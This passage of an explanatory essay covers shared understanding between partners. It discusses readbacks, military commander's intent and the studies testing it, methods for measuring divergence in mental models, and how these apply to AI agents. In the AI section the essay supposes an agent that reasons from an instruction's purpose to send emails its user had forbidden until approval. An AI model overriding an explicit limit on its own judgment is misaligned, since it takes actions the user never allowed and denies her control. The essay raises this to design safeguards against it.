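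The evidence from users is indirect. People easily trusted plausible plans in the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, and experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent often skip step-by-step approval. Neither finding shows how many people read what they approve, or how many misunderstandings a restatement prevents. A good test would put one wrong assumption into some plans and count how many users corrected it. A comparison group whose agents started without submitting a plan would help show whether the corrections were worth the reading time.

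Until someone runs such a test, designers can require more than a click for approval. Ines could click "approve" without noticing the number 46. If she had to type how many people should receive an invitation, she would enter 40, and the software could detect the mismatch and stop the agent even if she hadn't noticed the mistake.

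## Stating the purpose so that others can adapt the plan

A readback can show that someone has heard an instruction correctly, but the instruction may no longer make sense by the time they carry it out. Suppose a battalion commander orders Captain Reyes and her company to take a hill by noon. Enemy guns on the hill can hit a bridge that the battalion's whole brigade has to cross at two. Reyes reads the order back perfectly. At eleven she finds the hill empty because the enemy has moved the guns to a ridge farther north, from which they can still hit the bridge.

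If Reyes knows only the order, she may occupy the empty hill and report success. Knowing why her commander wanted the hill would let her go after the guns instead.

The purpose lasted longer than the order because it depended on fewer assumptions. The order made sense only if the brigade still needed the bridge, the guns were still on the hill, and Reyes could get there in time. The purpose depended only on the first of these. If each assumption had an independent 80 percent chance of holding until noon (an invented figure), the purpose would have an 80 percent chance of still being valid then, but the order only a 51 percent chance (0.8^3).

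### From Prussia to current doctrine

Armies call this approach mission command. According to the US Army manual *Mission Command* (2019), Prussian reformers began developing it after Napoleon defeated their army at Jena in 1806. (The manual mistakenly dates the battle to 1809.) They had realized that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, wanted orders to contain only the essentials. He also insisted that subordinates understand the purpose of an order, so that they could pursue it even if conditions forced them to depart from the order. The German army wrote the approach into its regulations in 1888.

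In *Mission Command*, Stewart (2009) repeats a story about a Prussian major who blamed a tactical mistake on his superior's instructions. The major said he had learned to treat a superior's order as if it came from the king. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he expected him to know when not to obey.

The American manual defines commander's intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over. Subordinates who know this should be able to achieve the result without further orders, even if the plan fails. Commanders should write the statement themselves and keep it to a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels below them can remember. If possible, they should deliver it in person so that people can ask about it.

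The US Army expects subordinates to follow the plan until they realize it no longer suits the situation. If there is time, they should tell the commander what has changed and what they propose, because the commander can work out how the proposal would affect other units. If they can't reach the commander, or would miss their chance by waiting, they should act within the commander's intent and report when they can. So Reyes should try the radio first and, if it fails, deal with the guns.

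### What an intent statement should contain

In the early 1990s Gary Klein, later the lead author of the chapter on common ground and joint activity, examined 35 intent statements from US Army exercises and proposed seven components. Reyes's commander might have filled them in like this:

| Component | Statement for Reyes |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the mission (higher-level goals) | The brigade must cross the bridge at two to reach a besieged town. |
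| Mission objective (image of the desired outcome) | No enemy guns can hit the bridge. |
| Plan sequence | Approach through the wood, take the hill by noon and dig in. |
| Rationale for the plan | The guns are on the hill, and the wood hides your approach. |
| Key decisions | If the guns are still firing at one, I'll decide whether to ask for a delay. |
| Anti-goals (outcomes to avoid) | A damaged bridge. |
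| Constraints and considerations | Stay west of the river, because our own artillery will be firing east of it. |

When Reyes finds the hill empty, the plan's sequence and the rationale for it no longer apply, but the rest still does. She should still stop the guns on the ridge without damaging the bridge or crossing the river. If the enemy had moved the guns east of the river, she would have to leave them to the artillery.

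The commanders in Klein's sample often left out higher-level goals, the most durable information. Only eight of the 35 statements included them, while more than a third of the content was details of the plan, which the rest of the order already covered. Klein thought the exercises might be partly responsible, because they included no activity by the larger formations whose goals the statements would have mentioned.

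The organizational theorist Karl Weick proposed a shorter format, which suits a spoken briefing. The leader explains the situation, what to do about it, why, and what to watch for, then asks the listeners to respond. Reyes's commander could have used the part on what to watch for to warn her that the guns might move. The request for a response resembles the receiver's synthesis in I-PASS, but also invites objections to the plan.

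Subordinates can show that they understand a purpose by proposing how to achieve it. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, asking him to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Grant could tell from this that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted with the others.

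### Testing whether subordinates understood

In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) tested how well intent statements work when plans fail. Four US Army battalion commanders and their staffs received a brigade order and wrote battalion orders, each with an intent statement. The four company commanders in each battalion used their battalion's order to prepare their own, then briefed them back to the battalion commander.

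The researchers then invented two changes for each battalion. In one, the company could not complete its mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said how they expected the company commanders to respond. The company commanders were filmed thinking aloud as they decided, and the battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether the decisions matched their intent.

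The 16 company commanders each faced two changes, which made 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders accepted 17 (53 percent) as matches, but Shattuck and Woods rejected six of those. In three, the company commanders had stayed where they were, as their superiors wanted, but only because they had misread the situation. The other three differed substantially from the expected decisions, and the battalion commanders had accepted them because the subordinates were "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 percent.

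Company commanders who matched the intent began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred specifically to the intent statement and acknowledged that they had to coordinate with neighboring units. Those who failed generally didn't mention the intent statement. Some also had other problems:

- One planned a move that he couldn't have completed in time, because he misjudged distances and speeds.
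- A few refused to act until they had more information.
- Some had information about the enemy but didn't take it into account.
- Some stuck to their assigned mission even when an event elsewhere on the battlefield threatened the larger goal.

Shattuck and Woods also blame the statements. Under Army doctrine at the time, intent was supposed to focus on the result, but commanders learned to include a method as well, often a very specific one. The statement then in effect repeated the plan, so it was no help once something unexpected blocked that plan. Shattuck and Woods recommend checking subordinates' understanding with hypothetical situations. Reyes's commander could have asked, "What will you do if the hill is empty?" The company commanders had briefed their plans back, but he could learn little from a plan for the expected situation about what they would do in a different one.

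### How bad is 34 percent?

The figure depends on what counts as success. A commander who cares only about the action taken would count all 17 matches, but someone interested in understanding should exclude the three that were lucky. It's less clear whether the three decisions along "the right lines" were failures.

Stewart objects that the experiment compared each decision with the one action the battalion commander had in mind, although an intent statement should allow several. If Reyes's commander expected her to attack the ridge and she instead hid the bridge behind smoke, her decision wouldn't match, but the brigade might still get across safely. Some of the 15 decisions that the battalion commanders rejected may have been acceptable too. Stewart suspects that the scoring reflects an American habit of using intent to lead subordinates to a particular solution, whereas British commanders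 use it to set limits within which subordinates can find their own. As support, though not proof, he cites a survey in which over 80 percent of 30 British officers rated the higher commander's intent above the assigned task or its purpose, compared with 40 percent of 30 Americans.

The experiment also had no group whose orders lacked an intent statement, so it can't show whether the statements helped. The company commanders might have done even worse without them. The experiment does show that including an intent statement in an order doesn't guarantee that subordinates will use it.

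Stewart reviewed several later tests in Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), a collection of research on the subject. Andrew Leggatt gave over 100 people in a multinational headquarters exercise a series of statements and asked whether each was true of the commander's intent, which avoided the problem of scoring a single solution. According to Philip Farrell's analysis of the same exercise, they were right 70 percent of the time. Guessing alone would give 50 percent, so if people guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 40 percent of the answers.

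Participants at sites in non-English-speaking countries did worse but were just as confident. The teams closest to the commander in the organization did best, mainly because they were better at recognizing what he did *not* want. Stewart suggests this may require more knowledge of what a commander leaves unsaid, since orders concentrate on what to do.

In an American and Singaporean experiment, teams with sophisticated command tools did worse on this kind of test than teams with basic ones.

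The wording of the statement can matter. In an experiment described in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, people ranked possible courses of action in a simulated law enforcement task. When the mission changed unexpectedly, their rankings agreed more if the intent statement had included values to guide their priorities. For Reyes, such a value might be "crossing on time matters more than holding any particular ground".

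People can agree with each other and still be wrong, though. In an Australian experiment by Peter Murphy, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another about how to respond to a new situation, but not with their superior. Checking with each other could have made them more confident in the same mistake.

### When people can use a stated purpose

A purpose is useful only to someone competent enough to find another way to achieve it. The company commander who misjudged distances needed better tactical knowledge, which a clearer intent statement wouldn't have supplied. Shared training matters too, because it gives people the same vocabulary and similar expectations of what a colleague will do. The US Army calls shared understanding "perishable" and tells commanders to keep communicating to maintain it.

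Subordinates also need permission to deviate, and they have to believe it's real. The manual quotes a 1941 regulation under which inaction and missed opportunities deserved harsher censure than errors of judgment. If Reyes has seen colleagues punished for leaving their assigned positions, she will probably stay on the empty hill regardless of the intent statement. The manual therefore advises commanders to accept honest mistakes during training, when they do less harm.

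Some situations call for closer control. In *Command Intent*, Bernd Horn warns that inexperienced subordinates and some coalition forces may not be ready for mission command, and that it may not suit a crisis that demands immediate action. The landing phase of an air assault also needs precise coordination. Stewart quotes a general who said that using mission command with people who don't understand it is likely to cause chaos, which is why coalitions tend to fall back on detailed orders.

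### How stated purposes go wrong

A purpose can be too vague to rule anything out. If the commander had told Reyes only to "support the brigade", she could have justified attacking the ridge, guarding the bridge or resting her soldiers for the afternoon.

Even a precise purpose can become outdated. Suppose at half past eleven the brigade commander chooses a different bridge and nobody tells Reyes. She may lose soldiers attacking guns that no longer threaten anyone. The higher goal, reaching the town, is still valid, but she can't work out from it which bridge the brigade will use. Someone who changes a purpose has to tell everyone who might act on it, including people who have already departed from the original plan and may be hard to find.

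People can also read their own wishes into a purpose. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann compare intent to an iceberg: the commander states a small part and assumes that others understand the rest. A captain who is eager for a fight may fill in the unstated part differently from a cautious one, and each may believe that the commander would approve. If neither sees a reason to ask, the result is a fundamental common ground breakdown. When there's time, the best protection is to explain a proposed change to the commander before acting on it.

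Finally, decisions that are sensible on their own can clash. If a neighboring company also sees the guns move, both may attack the ridge, leave the bridge unguarded and fire on each other by mistake. Moshe Dayan gave his commanders a great deal of independence during Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, and on one occasion a whole brigade stood watching while two others fought for an objective. The US Army tells subordinates to weigh the benefit of acting on their own against the risk of disrupting the overall operation. Reyes can't judge that risk without knowing what her neighbors are doing, so she needs updates even if she knows the purpose.

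### Reasons and limits for AI agents

Ines could also tell her AI agent the purpose of a task. Suppose she asks it to order 40 printed workbooks for Friday, and the printer can't deliver until Tuesday. An agent with only that instruction might accept the late delivery. If she had added that the trainees need the exercises for Monday's online session, it could look for another printer or prepare a digital version.

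But an agent can also use the reason for an instruction to justify breaking it. Suppose Ines also writes, "Don't email the trainees until I've approved the program, because I don't want to confuse them," and then a speaker withdraws. The agent may decide that the trainees will be more confused if they hear nothing, and email them a corrected program that Ines hasn't approved. A human assistant could make the same mistake, but an agent can send 40 emails before anyone notices.

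The handoff experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Wang, Goyal and colleagues suggest that it is better to state a limit outright than to leave the agent to infer it from a missing approval or a request for discretion.

Neither experiment compared an instruction with the same instruction plus a reason, and neither measured whether agents adapted well when a plan failed. A fair comparison would need to test two kinds of change in circumstances, one that makes the instruction pointless and one that makes breaking a limit look useful. If giving reasons improved the agent's decisions after the first kind of change but led to more violations after the second, a single average score could hide both effects.

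Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to separate goals that can be adapted from limits that must always hold. Pigeau and McCann make a similar distinction for armies. In their model, commander's intent covers only some of the solutions that are legal, ethical and professionally acceptable, so even an officer who rightly abandons an order must stay within those limits.

A limit can come with a reason, as long as the agent uses the reason only to extend the limit. Knowing that Ines wants to avoid confusion, the agent shouldn't post the unapproved program in the trainees' group chat either, even though she mentioned only email. But it shouldn't use the same reason to decide that one email would be fine. The drawback of this rule is that an outdated limit stays in force until someone lifts it, so the agent needs to know whom to ask and what it may do in the meantime. When an action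 can't be undone, delaying it unnecessarily usually does less harm than taking it by mistake.

Ines might therefore write: "The trainees need the exercises by Monday morning. Having them on time matters more than having them in print, so change the format if you need to. Don't send the trainees anything until I've approved the program, even if waiting seems to defeat the purpose. If you think I should change that rule, text me and carry on with the workbooks." The software would still have to preserve the rule through every compaction, and a lock on outgoing messages would protect the trainees if the agent ignored the rule.

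## How divergence between partners is measured

Shattuck and Woods compared what battalion commanders expected their subordinates to do with what the subordinates actually decided. Most measures of shared understanding leave out what one partner expects of the other. To find a fundamental common ground breakdown between partners A and B, a researcher has to know what A knows, what B knows, and what A believes B knows. The breakdown occurs when A is wrong about what B knows, so comparing A's knowledge with B's can't detect it.

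### A ten-item example

Here are ten facts about Mrs. Lind at the end of the original handoff, before anyone rewrote it:

| Fact | Day doctor knows it | Night doctor knows it | Day doctor thinks he knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six facts: kidney infection, weak heart, antibiotic, culture pending, someone must chase the result, comfortable since the afternoon | yes | yes | yes |
| Her blood pressure fell at 2 p.m. | yes | no | yes |
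| Fluid made her breathless | yes | no | yes |
| She should get no more fluid | yes | no | yes |
| Ibuprofen is unsafe for her | no | no | no |

The day doctor knows nine facts and expects the night doctor to know all nine, but he knows only six. She therefore wrongly presumes that they share the other three. The totals alone show that she is wrong about at least three facts, because nine minus six is three. With the same totals, she could be wrong about four if he had spotted the ibuprofen problem and missed one of the other facts.

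The Dice coefficient, a common measure of overlap, is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two people's totals. If the day doctor knows nine facts and her colleague knows six of them, it is (2 × 6) ÷ (9 + 6), or 0.80. If she then realizes that he knows only six, the overlap is still 0.80, but she can tell him the other three before she goes home.

Researchers also have to compare individual items, because totals can match by chance. If the day doctor expected her colleague to know six facts and he knew six, but not the same six, the totals would match even though she could be wrong about as many as four.

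Chang and colleagues measured this kind of error by interviewing interns. They also asked the incoming interns how well prepared they felt, which helps show whether someone who lacks a fact has any reason to ask for it.

### Comparing ratings as networks

Research on teams more often compares mental models, meaning people's working pictures of the task, the equipment and their partners. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, review the main methods. One of the most common works like this:

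1. Researchers analyze the task and list its main concepts.
2. Each partner, working alone, rates how closely each pair of concepts is related. Ten concepts make 45 pairs.
3. A program called Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network. It keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no chain of closer links already connects them.
4. The program compares the networks. For each concept, it divides the number of neighbors the networks share by the number that appear in either one, then averages the results.

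With four concepts, the two doctors' networks might look like this:

| Concept | Day doctor links it to | Night doctor links it to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | intensive care | intensive care, fluid | 0.5 |
| Fluid | breathlessness | low blood pressure | 0 |
| Breathlessness | fluid, intensive care | intensive care | 0.5 |
| Intensive care | low blood pressure, breathlessness | low blood pressure, breathlessness | 1 |

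The average is 0.5, but the zero for fluid is more useful because it shows where the doctors would act differently. A study that reports only the average leaves that out.

Ratings show how people think a task works, so they can miss new facts, such as a drop in blood pressure that afternoon. They also omit what each person believes about the other. Researchers could measure this by asking the day doctor to fill in a second grid as she thinks the night doctor would.

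Other studies have people sort cards, arrange concepts on a map, or rate how much they agree with statements about the task. All these methods can measure similarity without measuring accuracy. Two doctors who both think ibuprofen is safe for Mrs. Lind agree perfectly even if they are both wrong, so researchers who care about accuracy compare each person's answers with an expert's.

### Freezing the task

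People's knowledge of the current situation changes faster than their ideas about how a task works. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures that knowledge in a simulator. A researcher stops the simulation without warning, blanks the displays, and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. Lu, Coster and de Winter used a similar method, having people place cars on a plan of the road from memory.

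With two partners, the researcher questions each separately. Suppose a simulation of the flight to Miami stops just after the second control center, without full data on the storms, orders the plane back to its old route. If the researcher also asks the captain what the controller would say, the captain's wrong prediction reveals the breakdown while the plane still has plenty of fuel.

But that question could make the captain wonder whether the controller knows about the storms, and he might mention them as soon as the simulation restarts. The measurement would then have prompted the repair. Researchers can hide the question among many others, or compare these runs with runs that never stop. They can also end the run at the freeze, but then they can't learn when the partners would have noticed the problem on their own.

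Questions asked with the displays blank also test memory. A controller may score badly because she can't recall a plane's altitude, even though she could normally read it from her screen. And the method requires pausing the work, which researchers can't do on a real hospital ward.

### Conversation and behavior

Researchers can use recordings of ordinary work to measure divergence without interrupting anyone. They can count acknowledgments, clarifying questions and repairs, as Shaikh and colleagues did. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) looks for misalignment in chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system.

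Another sign is how much partners need to say. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which pairs communicated more efficiently over time as they developed their own names for things. Shorter messages can therefore indicate growing common ground, but they can also come from someone who wrongly thinks a partner already knows the rest, as with the day doctor's handoff sheet. An analyst also has little to count when nobody asks a question.

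Partners' behavior can also be evidence of divergence. They may ask for information they have already received, duplicate each other's work, or ask why someone is doing something. Researchers can also use these signs to measure how long a divergence lasted, which was about a day for Ines and Tom.

A careful partner may repeat a request just to check, so a repeated request doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong. Behavioral signs also appear late, and some breakdowns never produce any.

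### Do teams with similar models perform better?

Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000), in *The Influence Of Shared Mental Models On Team Process And Performance*, used relatedness ratings to compare partners' mental models. In their study, 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a computer combat simulation. Each student separately rated how closely concepts about the task were related, and did the same for concepts about teamwork. Pairs whose ratings were more alike on either subject later worked together better and performed better.

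The quality of the pairs' teamwork statistically accounted for the whole link between similar models and performance. This fits the theory that shared models help people coordinate. But the researchers measured similarity instead of assigning it, so two students who both understood the game well could have had similar ratings and high scores for that reason alone.

Later reviews found the same positive relationship across many kinds of team. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies covering 3,738 teams, including studies of similar models, accurate models, and teams whose members knew different things. The correlation with performance was 0.33 as measured and 0.38 after correction for measurement error. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.35 across 107 studies.

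A correlation of 0.33 is useful for comparing groups of teams but weak for judging a single team. If both scores follow a bell curve, a team in the top half for shared understanding has about a 61 percent chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

The correlation was higher when people judged a team's performance (0.44) than when researchers used objective results (0.31). DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted this, partly because raters may give credit to teams whose members seem to understand one another. Measures of what people tell each other may predict performance about as well as measures of what they think. Grote and Kozlowski (2023), in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*, cite a correlation of 0.42 between information sharing and team performance.

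The choice of method matters too. In their review of 23 studies of similar models, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found these corrected correlations:

| How researchers collected the models | Correlation with teamwork | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Questionnaires | -0.05 | 0.39 |

They conclude that a method must capture how people organize their knowledge to predict how well those people work together. But each figure comes from only three to nine studies, and they warn against detailed comparisons between methods. The table is better evidence that the methods measure different things than that any one method is best.

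### When divergence is healthy

Partners don't need to know all the same things. Levesque, Wilson and Wholey (2001), in *Cognitive divergence and shared mental models in software development project teams*, found that team members' mental models grew less alike as their roles became more specialized. That could be an efficient division of labor. A programmer who maintains the database doesn't need to know how a colleague chose the screen's colors. But the difference in what they know becomes a problem if she renames a field that the screen depends on and wrongly assumes her colleague knows.

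The larger 2010 review supports the idea that differences can help. Having members who held different knowledge and knew who knew what correlated with team performance at 0.44, compared with 0.32 for having similar or accurate models. The correlations with teamwork quality were 0.62 and 0.29. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues updated the review in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2017). They again found that divided knowledge predicted teamwork better, but similar knowledge now predicted performance better. The evidence therefore doesn't settle which matters more for performance.

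Some studies measure whether team members know who knows what by asking them. In one study that the 2010 review uses as an example, people answered three questions on a five-point scale. This knowledge seems close to what a researcher needs to detect a breakdown, but people can be wrong about whether they have it. Mrs. Lind's day doctor would have given herself a high score. To test her, a researcher would have to ask her what the night doctor knows and then check with him.

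A missing fact is a hazard when someone needs it to act and can't get it in time, and their partner thinks they already know it. The night doctor could manage without the two o'clock blood pressure reading if he knew not to give fluid, yet an overlap score counts both facts equally. A more informative score would count only the facts a partner needs and weight each by the harm its absence could do.

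A healthy difference between partners can also become dangerous over time. At six in the evening, the night doctor could have asked the day doctor about fluid, but by two in the morning the day doctor had gone home. Lim and Klein (2006) cite theorists who make the related point that similar mental models help most when people have to act fast and have little chance to talk.

It is safer for the day doctor to underestimate what her colleague knows than to overestimate it, but she then spends time repeating what he knows, and he may stop listening before she reaches the part he needs.

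### Tracking common ground automatically

Software could in principle track common ground during a conversation and warn partners when their understanding diverges. *TRACE* (2025) describes a system that tracks a group's shared beliefs in real time from speech, gestures and actions.

In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) tested how well such tracking works. Groups of four built a structure from large Lego blocks. Three "directors" each had a picture of a different side, while the builder had no picture but was the only one allowed to touch the blocks. The researchers' software assumed that people believe what they see, what they act on and what they say. When at least two people accepted that a block belonged in a certain place, the software added that belief to the common ground. It stopped counting anyone who expressed doubt as sharing the belief,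 and deleted the belief if someone rejected it.

Zhu and colleagues also gave language models the same human-checked record of speech, gestures and actions, and asked them to list the group's shared beliefs. At the end of a session, the Dice overlap between a model's list and the software's list averaged 0.36 for GPT-5-mini (with GPT-5 used where it failed) and 0.22 and 0.14 for two small open models. Larger, more recent models might do better.

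The low overlap doesn't show which list was wrong. The researchers worked out the structure that the software's list implied, and its overlap with what the groups had built was only 0.37. The built structure isn't a perfect record of beliefs either, because a director may let a block stay without agreeing that it belongs there.

Software that counts a belief as common ground when two people accept it can also record agreement when they accept the same words but mean different things, as Clark's father and son did with their shell. The rule measures overlap in what people express, so it can miss what each wrongly assumes about the other.

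The main results cover only nine groups. The researchers separately analyzed a tenth, which failed to build the right structure and took 54 minutes, compared with an average of seven minutes for the others. A tool for detecting divergence needs testing on many groups like the tenth.

### Comparing a person's picture with an AI agent's

Methods for measuring divergence between people and AI agents are less developed. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) still lists as an open question how to measure whether a person and an AI expect the same things to happen and have the same priorities.

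Some recent work covers parts of the problem. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether what a user and an agent have settled together survives compression into the agent's memory and guides the agent's actions in a later session. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) provides records of people working together, with notes on their mental models at each action. Researchers could use these records to test an agent's guesses about a partner.

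*Communication to Completion* (2025) proposes an "Alignment Factor", a number representing how well language-model agents share an understanding of their task. Communication changes the number, and the simulation is designed to make agents more efficient when the number is higher. Better results at higher values therefore wouldn't show that the number measures shared understanding.

A researcher can copy an agent, question the copy and then discard it, so the questions can't prompt the original to repair anything. Li and colleagues used a separate copy to score what an agent had understood about a client's project. If a researcher had copied Ines's agent just before it sent the invitations and asked the copy whom it was about to invite, it would have named 46 people, while Ines would have predicted 40.

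Questioning Ines could still make her realize that she had never mentioned the limit, so the freezing problem remains for her. The copy's answer also needs checking against what the original does next, since agents don't always follow their stated plans.

Finding out what the agent assumes Ines knows is harder. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out that tools for explaining AI often help the person understand the AI, while the AI keeps no model of the person. Counting the instructions that survive in a summary or handoff note doesn't measure what the agent assumes the user knows or what the user believes the agent received.

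### How far the measures have been validated

The ratings and questionnaires have the most evidence behind them, but it mainly shows that teams with higher scores tend to perform better, not that a low score identifies a particular misunderstanding in time to correct it. The automatic trackers have had much smaller tests, and researchers don't yet have a reliable record of people's beliefs to compare the trackers' results with.

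Researchers could test any of these measures by deliberately creating a misunderstanding. In a simulation, they could tell one partner that a meeting has moved and let the other assume they have the same information. A good measure should detect that discrepancy before it surprises either partner, and should rarely flag pairs who received the same information. Researchers would also need a comparison group that they don't question, to see whether the questions themselves lead partners to share what they know.

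DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus note that pairwise ratings and card sorting are least feasible in disaster response, the military and medicine, where shared models may matter most. A hospital ward could use a shorter test, in which the outgoing doctor predicts what her colleague will do if one particular thing goes wrong overnight and the colleague answers the same question separately. Chang and colleagues' interviews came close to this, but 72 patients are too few to show whether mismatches between the two answers lead to injuries.
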